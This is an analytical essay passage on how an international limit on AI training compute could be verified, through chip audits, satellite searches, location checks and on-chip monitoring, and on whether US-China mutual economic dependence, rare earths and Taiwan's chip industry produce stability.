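A chip registry like the one in Belfield's scheme would be hard to keep accurate, because Nvidia sells chips directly, through server builders and through distributors, who supply many small resellers. Auditors could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these audits as low, because smugglers can forge documents.

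It is better to see the chips themselves. If a fraction *m* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one missing chip. This works about as well for a registry of ten million chips as for one of 100,000. However, 1 percent of ten million is 100,000 chips, about enough to train a frontier model. Auditors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from the larger registry.

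Auditors could check chips without travelling to each one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country. Chinese companies would be very unlikely to send their chips to an American embassy, so a joint limit would need a neutral inspection site.

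Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, if a registry were a year behind in recording replacements, a check of 300 chips would find at least one missing for this reason about 74 percent of the time. A missing chip should therefore be investigated before anyone is penalised.

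Sampling also can't find a chip that nobody registered. All 300 chips could be in place while 100,000 others ran somewhere else. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and any that exists is probably much smaller.

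### Searching for undeclared sites

Large data centres are visible from space because they must shed so much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which it equates with about 10,000 H100s (nearer 7,000 by the earlier estimate, which includes cooling). The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside one that small would stand out.

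Smaller sites are much harder to find. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as many other buildings, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

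The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out a government hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it says the upper end would be difficult. A cluster of 10,000 would need about 290 days for the forbidden run, and one of 100,000 would need about 29.

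*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore adds other sources of evidence. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records can point to a hidden site. Inspectors can also check that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms. Whistleblowers may help most with large secret projects, which have more employees who could report them.

Because international nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities, they failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Afterwards, they began to consider everything they knew about a country's nuclear capabilities.

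### Inspectors and faked servers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers physical inspections usable immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. AI Frontiers is very optimistic about this approach and compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the air traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for declared data centres, but inspectors would not be watching a hidden one.

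Even at a declared site, inspectors have to check that the servers are genuine. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with dummies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can detect such dummies by switching on a sample of the machines and verifying each chip's identity electronically.

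Video inspections cost less, but a cheat could use AI to fake the footage. An auditor can make that harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than a visit and recommend visits for high-risk exports or when another check has found something odd.

### Location checks by signal delay

Modern AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to prove their identity. In a location check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a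 server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Guangzhou, which is about 2,500 kilometres away.

The method is less conclusive near a border, because a circle of that size around Hanoi includes a large area of China. Officials could draw a smaller circle by assuming that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, but then a smuggler with a faster private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. More servers near borders would help. Extraction of a chip's key would be a worse problem, because another machine close to the server could then answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem.

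A chip also has to be running and connected to reply. If smugglers take it from a warehouse, officials will notice only that it has never reported, and only if they expected it to. Still, the check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

Engineers have already tried a simple version on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country they were in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI chips to use it. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI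 chips amid security concerns*. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

The Chip Security Act, the American bill on chip location, would extend such checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, certificates from American companies, signal checks and other methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's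 account.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders cleared the bill in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but it is not yet law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the "periodic" audits in the committee's version of March 2026, because owners could move the evidence if they knew when the auditors were coming. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the checks. The bill covers chips sent to or within foreign countries, which leaves a larger gap for a joint limit. It would give China no information about chips in Texas, and it would not cover Huawei's chips in China.

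### China's objection to tracking

China objected early to American proposals to put tracking and positioning functions in exported chips. Its government summoned Nvidia over them in the summer of 2025, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Nvidia responded in English and Chinese that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways in) or kill switches (ways to turn them off remotely). It argued that such features would give hackers a way to attack the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

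A location check need not include either feature. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by saying that it forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that a tracking system accepted today would later be used to cut off supply.

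Location checks would probably be easier for China to accept if they applied equally to American chips and a neutral agency ran the servers. The checks would then show each side where the other's data centres are. That is the purpose of an agreement, but it would also give military planners a list of targets.

### Checking what the chips are doing

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs after the fact. Software on each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The company would keep the code, the data and intermediate copies of the weights from every large run. An inspector would take the records from a few chips and have the company show which declared run each came from. The inspector could then repeat a small part of that run to test whether it produced those weights.

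The same sampling formula applies to the saved records. If 1 percent of them came from a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from that run.

But repeating a run requires the company's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. The inspector would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order".

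A company could instead account for its chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the company proved what the chips were doing for 90 percent of that time, 7.2 million chip-hours would be unexplained, about a tenth of what the forbidden run needs. Ten data centres with the same gap could together complete the run in a month, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across all of a country's sites and keep a running total from month to month.

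They could also try to recognise training from outside, for example by its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested it against people who are disguising their work.

Limits on the connections between chips look more promising. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow each group only a narrow link to the outside. A link carrying one megabyte a second would be enough for about 5,000 copies of a model to write 50 word fragments a second each. But a training run spread over many such groups would have to send its adjustments to the weights through the same links. For a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, sending one full set would take nearly 12 days, and training needs many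 thousands of sets. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not need to see the code. Developers are getting better at training with less communication, though, so the links would have to become narrower over time.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the same link by recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that neither government has to trust the processors inside. Someone would still have to check the records against what the company had declared, and the method does not cover undeclared chips.

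### When the methods would be ready

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of power use are available now. Meters inside the chip that count operations, mathematical proofs of what a training run did, and hardware that enforces a limit automatically all need more research.

Ansari quotes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated, and a few governments might no longer be able to require the new designs everywhere.

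Security hardware would take up little space on the chip. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each, or about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors in total. H100s already have counters for operations and data traffic, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. These counters may be good enough for monitoring a company that wants to cooperate, but not a government that wants to cheat.

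*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also finds that most methods need years of research, but it argues that physical access can often replace them. It describes a secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip in a tamper-evident case, which might avoid the wait for new chips. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and power meters. Governments that want less intrusion would have to wait for the hardware or start funding its development before they have an agreement.

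### Better algorithms and a rival's hardware

The optimistic case for verification is that there are few advanced chip factories and that a frontier training run now needs a site large enough for satellites to see. The second advantage will probably disappear sooner. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100s today and the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, it will take about 10,000 in 15 months. If a pause slowed research so that the requirement only halved each year, the same drop would take a little over three years.

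Governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Four agreements reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One would also require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need nearly five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so that rule leaves a wide margin. However, nobody could find a cluster that small from outside.

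A government could also use small secret sites to improve algorithms faster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a government that develops forbidden methods on a small hidden cluster and then uses them in a large declared one. Inspectors who reviewed the training at the declared site might notice the new methods. They would not have that chance if the government could also run the training at a hidden site, which becomes easier as training needs fewer chips.

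Even an accurate meter is useful only if both sides trust its readings. China would have to trust the counters in Nvidia's chips, and the United States those in Huawei's. Open designs, which Ansari mentions for one kind of security processor, would let each side's engineers look for hidden functions, but the engineers would still have to check that the factory had followed the design. Inspections and recorders outside the chips avoid some of this distrust, but they give foreigners more access to the building where the chips are kept.

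Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation if the penalty is heavy enough. In the earlier game, a penalty of 5 points would deter cheating if the chance of detection was above 40 percent. Three independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site would together have a 66 percent chance. But a government might hide a site from both satellites and aircraft by putting it underground, so it is better to combine satellites with supplier records and informants.

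Investigators must also find a hidden cluster before it finishes training a forbidden model. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would now need about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. After another year of improvement at a sixfold annual rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 48 days.

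## Whether mutual dependence produces stability

Inspectors would probably miss some cheating, so an agreement on AI needs a heavy penalty for cheating. The usual proposal is to cut off the cheat's supplies, but China can cut off American supplies too. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can do the other serious economic harm in this way. It has clearly existed between the United States and China since 2025, and some analysts think it keeps their disputes under control.

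Stability can mean that governments threaten each other with embargoes but settle before breaking off trade, that neither side gains by striking first, or that the arrangement lasts for many years. A truce can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, two governments might settle every dispute for a year while each hurries to build the mines or factories that would let it win the next one.

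### Trade as a restraint and as a cause of war

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* describes the two main positions and finds considerable evidence for both. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace because it makes war more costly. Realists reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable, and that the state may try to escape by seizing the resources and markets it needs.

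In *When Trade Leads to War*, Dale Copeland (2022), a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tries to explain when each side is right. He argues that leaders act on the trade they expect in future, whatever its current level. If they expect trade to continue, they are cautious, because it will make their country stronger. If they expect others to cut them off, they foresee decline and may fight while they still can. His main example is Japan, which depended on oil controlled by the Americans and the British and went to war after the American embargo of 1941.

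Copeland's book covers 40 historical periods, and he concludes that economic interdependence had a moderate to strong influence in 30 of them, according to Responsible Statecraft. This count shows that trade often mattered, but it does not show that losing trade usually led to war.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) quantifies the liberal argument. In its model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and the one that would lose more from a war makes a concession to avoid it. Each knows its own losses better than its rival does, so each has a reason to understate them. If both understate them too much, the talks fail and war follows. Trade makes this less likely because both sides would lose more from a war.

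Applied to the United States and China, the model implies that higher American tariffs would strengthen Washington's bargaining position but increase the risk of war. The best tariff on Chinese goods would be 13 percent if the risk of war did not matter, and 8 percent once the model includes it. The 13 percent tariff is best again only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully has already fallen to about 60 percent, because limiting the losses from a war is then more important.

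These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model also takes disputes as given, so it leaves out Copeland's main worry, that cutting trade could itself cause a dispute. If he is right, the model understates the danger of cutting trade.

### "Economic MAD"

Natalucci and Rebucci call the present relationship between the United States and China "economic MAD", after mutually assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Here the threat is economic disruption, since the United States can withhold chip technology and China can withhold rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets of electric motors and many weapons. China mines more than 60 percent of rare earths and processes 90 percent. On this view, China does not need to match American power, as long as it can do enough economic harm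 in return to deter an American attack.

They test this idea against an older one, that only the United States has real leverage. The table gives the predictions of each.

| Evidence | If only the United States has leverage | If both countries have it |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Washington escalates and China gives way | Both escalate with comparable force |
| Retaliation and settlement | China's retaliation is only symbolic | Both stand down but keep their controls ready |
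| What companies report | Executives mention only American restrictions | They mention Chinese restrictions too |

For the last prediction, Natalucci and Rebucci measured how often companies mentioned each country's restrictions in earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors. American technology restrictions dominated from 2019 to late 2024. Mentions of Chinese rare-earth restrictions then rose, and by the end of 2025 the gap between the two was less than ten percentage points. This is good evidence that executives had begun to worry about China's controls, but it doesn't measure the damage from those controls or show that fear of damage restrained either government.

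The evidence for the other two predictions comes mainly from 2025. Natalucci and Rebucci published in August 2026, when they already knew how 2025 had gone, so events since publication are a fairer test.

### From the April 2025 licences to the Busan truce

The escalation began with tariffs. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a further 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which brought the total to 54 percent. Two days later China announced a 34 percent tariff of its own and began to require export licences for seven rare earths. By 12 April the American tariff had reached 145 percent and the Chinese one 125 percent.

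At talks in Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to remove most of these increases for 90 days. Over the summer Washington also eased its restrictions on chip design software and let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. China still required licences for rare-earth exports, and American manufacturers still had trouble getting supplies.

Teer (2025) concludes in *Tech War 2.0* that China's cuts in mineral exports forced Washington to bargain over security controls that it had treated as non-negotiable. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Beijing also shut out American goods, counting on farm states to press for a settlement. The European Union, by contrast, accepted high American tariffs to keep its access to the American market.

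On 29 September the Commerce Department released the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by companies on its export restriction lists. The rule adds shareholdings together, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. Natalucci and Rebucci say this closed a loophole that had let Huawei and others obtain American technology through unlisted subsidiaries.

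China replied ten days later with six coordinated announcements, its most comprehensive package of export controls so far. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the controls risked shutting down the American car industry. Trump then threatened a 100 percent tariff starting in November.

Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October package for a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, dropped the 100 percent tariff and halved another. China also agreed to buy American soybeans and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and several other minerals (Lowenkron, 2025, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies*). Neither government repealed its controls, an arrangement Natalucci and Rebucci compare to keeping warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch them.

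The dispute had stopped well short of a complete break. Washington had also moved first, in September, and had to suspend its measure within weeks, so moving first had not helped it.

### The position after Shenzhen

Short extensions have kept the truce in force past its first expiry dates. In September 2026 the two governments extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that China welcomed the extension. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to the same date, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), and Washington did the same for its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as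 an exchange.

A week later Washington issued its rule on data centres serving Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings. Beijing soon had an easy way to retaliate, because the suspension of its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Letting it expire could have done real harm, since China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need. But five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China extended the suspension to 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It still forbids sales of the minerals to the American military.

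This looks more like the older idea than economic MAD, because Washington escalated and China did not reply in kind. But Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. Xi also wants calm before a leadership congress in 2027. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the trip, according to CNA. An economist quoted by NDTV thinks China held back on rare earths because it needed Trump's help to stop further controls.

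It is too early to choose between these explanations, but mutual vulnerability did not stop Washington from adding a major control during the truce. It may be better at preventing complete cutoffs than a series of restrictions that are each too small to justify ending the truce.

Both sides have imposed many smaller restrictions. In August China tightened controls on drone parts for the United States and called its response "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). On 25 November Washington announced a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The tariff is within the level already agreed with China but could double if talks collapse, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. On 30 November China announced export controls on humanoid robots, and American agencies warned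 companies about the risks of doing business in China.

The truce was nevertheless still in force on 5 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that Washington has complained that China has not eased rare-earth supplies as promised.

Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the Affiliates Rule will return after 10 January unless Washington acts. China's pause on the October controls ends the same day. If talks merely stalled, both sets of controls could return without either government deciding to escalate. One advantage of the matching dates is that each government can withhold its extension until it is sure of the other's.

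By Copeland's reasoning, two-month extensions are a poor basis for peace. A factory takes years to build, and its owner can't plan on supplies that may stop in January. The new Congress also meets that month, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects more tit-for-tat then, with China resorting to rare-earth restrictions. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thinks the MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking equipment, would probably cross a Chinese red line.

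### Whose lever lasts longer

*The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) argues that if both countries used their controls fully, American chip controls would last longer than Chinese rare earth controls. When China restricts rare earths, prices rise and mines and refineries elsewhere become profitable. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found new suppliers. Refining methods are widely known, and Western countries developed many of them decades ago. A ban also hurts Chinese manufacturers that use the same metals. Chips, by contrast, keep improving, so a Chinese company that copies one generation is still behind the next.

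This argument is convincing for the more common rare earths. It is weaker for dysprosium and terbium, because nearly all their processing is in China and new sources will take longer, as Camba concedes. He expects new refineries and magnet plants to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity. Natalucci and Rebucci think independence from Chinese processing is at least five years away, and that China will need five to ten years to replace American design software and EUV machines. These ranges overlap, so China's leverage from rare earths may not end much sooner than the leverage against it from software and EUV machines.

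Part of Camba's argument about chips is also out of date. He expected limited H200 sales to keep China dependent on American chips and help pay for the next generation, but Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The country with the longer-lasting leverage may not win a crisis. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks or months, whereas a shortage of chips holds back AI over years. Washington might therefore settle first even if it would win a ten-year contest. Stocks give it some time, since the American defence reserve could supply selected manufacturers for several months, and Hyundai holds about a year's supply for its electric and hybrid cars. Camba and Teer may both be right, but about different periods: Camba about the next decade and Teer about 2025.

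Suspending controls does not fully restore the old dependence. After the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019, companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier outside China. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* argues that many companies will keep their new suppliers after tensions ease, because they have already paid to switch. China's leverage may therefore keep weakening during the truce.

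### Why a fading lever tempts its holder

A nuclear first strike might destroy some of the other side's missiles, but an economic cutoff can't disarm anyone. China, for example, would still have its refineries if it lost American chips. That removes one reason to cut off supplies first, but a government may still want to use its leverage before losing it.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a supplier could threaten a cutoff this year and win a small concession worth 5 points to the supplier, or wait for a more important dispute, which may arise in year 4, and win a concession worth 20. The buyer would lose 10 points by making the larger concession, so it would give in only if it would lose more from a cutoff.

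| Year | Cost of a cutoff if the buyer is already replacing the supplier | Cost if the buyer will do so only after a threat, and the supplier waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |

If the buyer is already replacing the supplier, a cutoff in year 4 would cost it only 3 points, so it would refuse the larger demand. The supplier gains nothing by waiting and should take the 5 points now. If the buyer will remain dependent until someone threatens it, the supplier can afford to wait. Let *p* be the chance that the important dispute arises. Waiting is then worth 20*p* points on average, and it is the better choice when

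20*p* > 5, or *p* > 0.25.

China's position with rare earths is now closer to the first case, since its 2025 export controls led other countries to build refineries that they will probably finish whether or not China restricts exports again. If Camba is right that China's leverage will not last, Beijing has more reason to use it before the early 2030s. Washington would be similarly tempted to use its own leverage if it thought China was about to make equivalent chips and machines.

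Copeland describes a similar calculation in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2010 explorers found a gas field of about two trillion cubic metres in eastern Ukraine, and in 2013 Ukraine signed an agreement with Shell to develop it. The gas could have ended Ukraine's dependence on Russia and competed with Russian sales to Europe. Copeland thinks the prospect of losing this leverage contributed to a sense in Moscow that it was "now or never", although most accounts put more weight on Putin's ambitions and Russian fears about security.

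A buyer can reduce the danger by building a stockpile, which within months makes a cutoff less harmful and leaves the supplier less time to act. The supplier can also try to keep buyers from leaving. According to Martin, the United States accused Beijing of this in its warning of 30 November, citing rules that discourage foreign companies from moving supply chains out of China. China's commerce ministry says its laws are defensive and do not target any country, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. If the rules do slow such moves, Beijing may also feel less pressure to use its leverage soon.

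### Taiwan and the silicon shield

More than 90 percent of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, according to Brookings (2026). The "silicon shield" argument is that this protects the island, which China claims, because China would lose its chip supply by attacking and the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its own supply.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the whole supply chain protects Taiwan. It calls this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. TSMC needs Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, so its factories would soon stop if China captured them. If TSMC could make chips with only Taiwanese inputs, China could gain by capturing the factories. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly developed a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

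Fear of losing Taiwanese chips can deter China only if China still receives them. In August 2022 Copeland wrote that China got more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips from Taiwan, and he advised Washington to reassure Beijing that this supply would continue. Two months later the United States instead began restricting China's access to advanced chips. China has not invaded Taiwan, so the restrictions have not had the worst effect Copeland feared. But they reduced what Chinese AI developers would lose in a war.

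Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that China could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI by taking Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the same argument. They expect an invasion to hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West depends on Taiwan for new AI chips while China is investing heavily in its own factories. They think an invasion could even give China a decisive advantage.

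They are probably right about the loss of new chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC for nearly all its chips, while Huawei gets most of its chips from Chinese factories, so Huawei might become the larger producer for a while.

A decisive Chinese advantage would take much longer. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in large known clusters, so China would have to add four times its present stock to catch up, even if American firms added nothing. Allied suppliers would presumably stop maintaining China's chipmaking machines, and Intel and Samsung could make some advanced chips for American firms. Beijing would also have to consider sanctions, which Copeland thinks would devastate the Chinese economy if they resembled those on Russia.

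Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and other countries to build chip factories at home. In January 2026, Taiwan agreed to invest $250 billion in the United States and guarantee another $250 billion in credit (Messingschlager, 2026, *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*). American factories would make an attack on Taiwan less damaging to American AI, and so less attractive to a government that wanted to cause that damage.

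Pham and Scholten warn that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan's factories if it could do without them. They therefore support TSMC's plant in Arizona, which still needs parts from allies, but do not support moving the whole supply chain to America. Their warning applies only to the part of American support that depends on chips. Brookings also sees American support for Taiwan as a sign of resolve to uphold the regional order.

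### Deterring a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose restraining AI rivals through deterrence rather than trade. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect them to disable its project. Other states would have a reason to intervene because that state could impose its will on them if the project succeeded, or endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI. They could start by spying, then turn to sabotage and cyberattacks, and in an extreme case attack a data centre.

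*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters the leading AI powers from seeking dominance over one another, because nobody can fully protect a large data centre. To keep a dispute from turning into a war, it recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response and build large data centres far from cities. It also recommends inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial services, and a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to let inspectors in.

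One weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a government can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but must stop an AI project before it succeeds. To do that, it needs to know how close the project is, which is becoming harder to judge as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. A government that can't tell may attack a harmless project, or act early because waiting seems too dangerous. This kind of deterrence could therefore encourage governments to strike first, unless inspections are good enough to reassure both sides.

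The threat of sabotage is also less credible against gradual progress. Sabotaging one training run might delay the developer by a few months, while the attacker risks a conflict with another nuclear power. Few governments would take that risk to stop a model slightly better than the last one, but a series of small improvements could give a rival a large lead.

### Why economic restraint doesn't limit AI

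The Busan truce is a trade deal. It does not limit the number or size of the AI models trained in either country, and recent talks on AI guardrails have not added such a limit. The truce may even help developers in both countries, since subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies can still buy some American technology and American manufacturers can get more Chinese minerals.

Mutual vulnerability can also make an AI limit harder to enforce, because China could cut off rare earths in response to the trade restrictions that Goldstein and Salib propose.

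The same dependence could support a limit on AI training if both governments made supplies conditional on keeping to the limit. At present they use their control of supplies in disputes over tariffs and export controls, so neither loses supplies by training a larger model.

Rare earths may also be badly suited to this purpose. Natalucci and Rebucci acknowledge that a cutoff cannot directly affect the companies at the core of America's technological lead. It would hurt car and weapons makers first, and AI companies could keep training on the chips they already had while the US government decided whether to give in.
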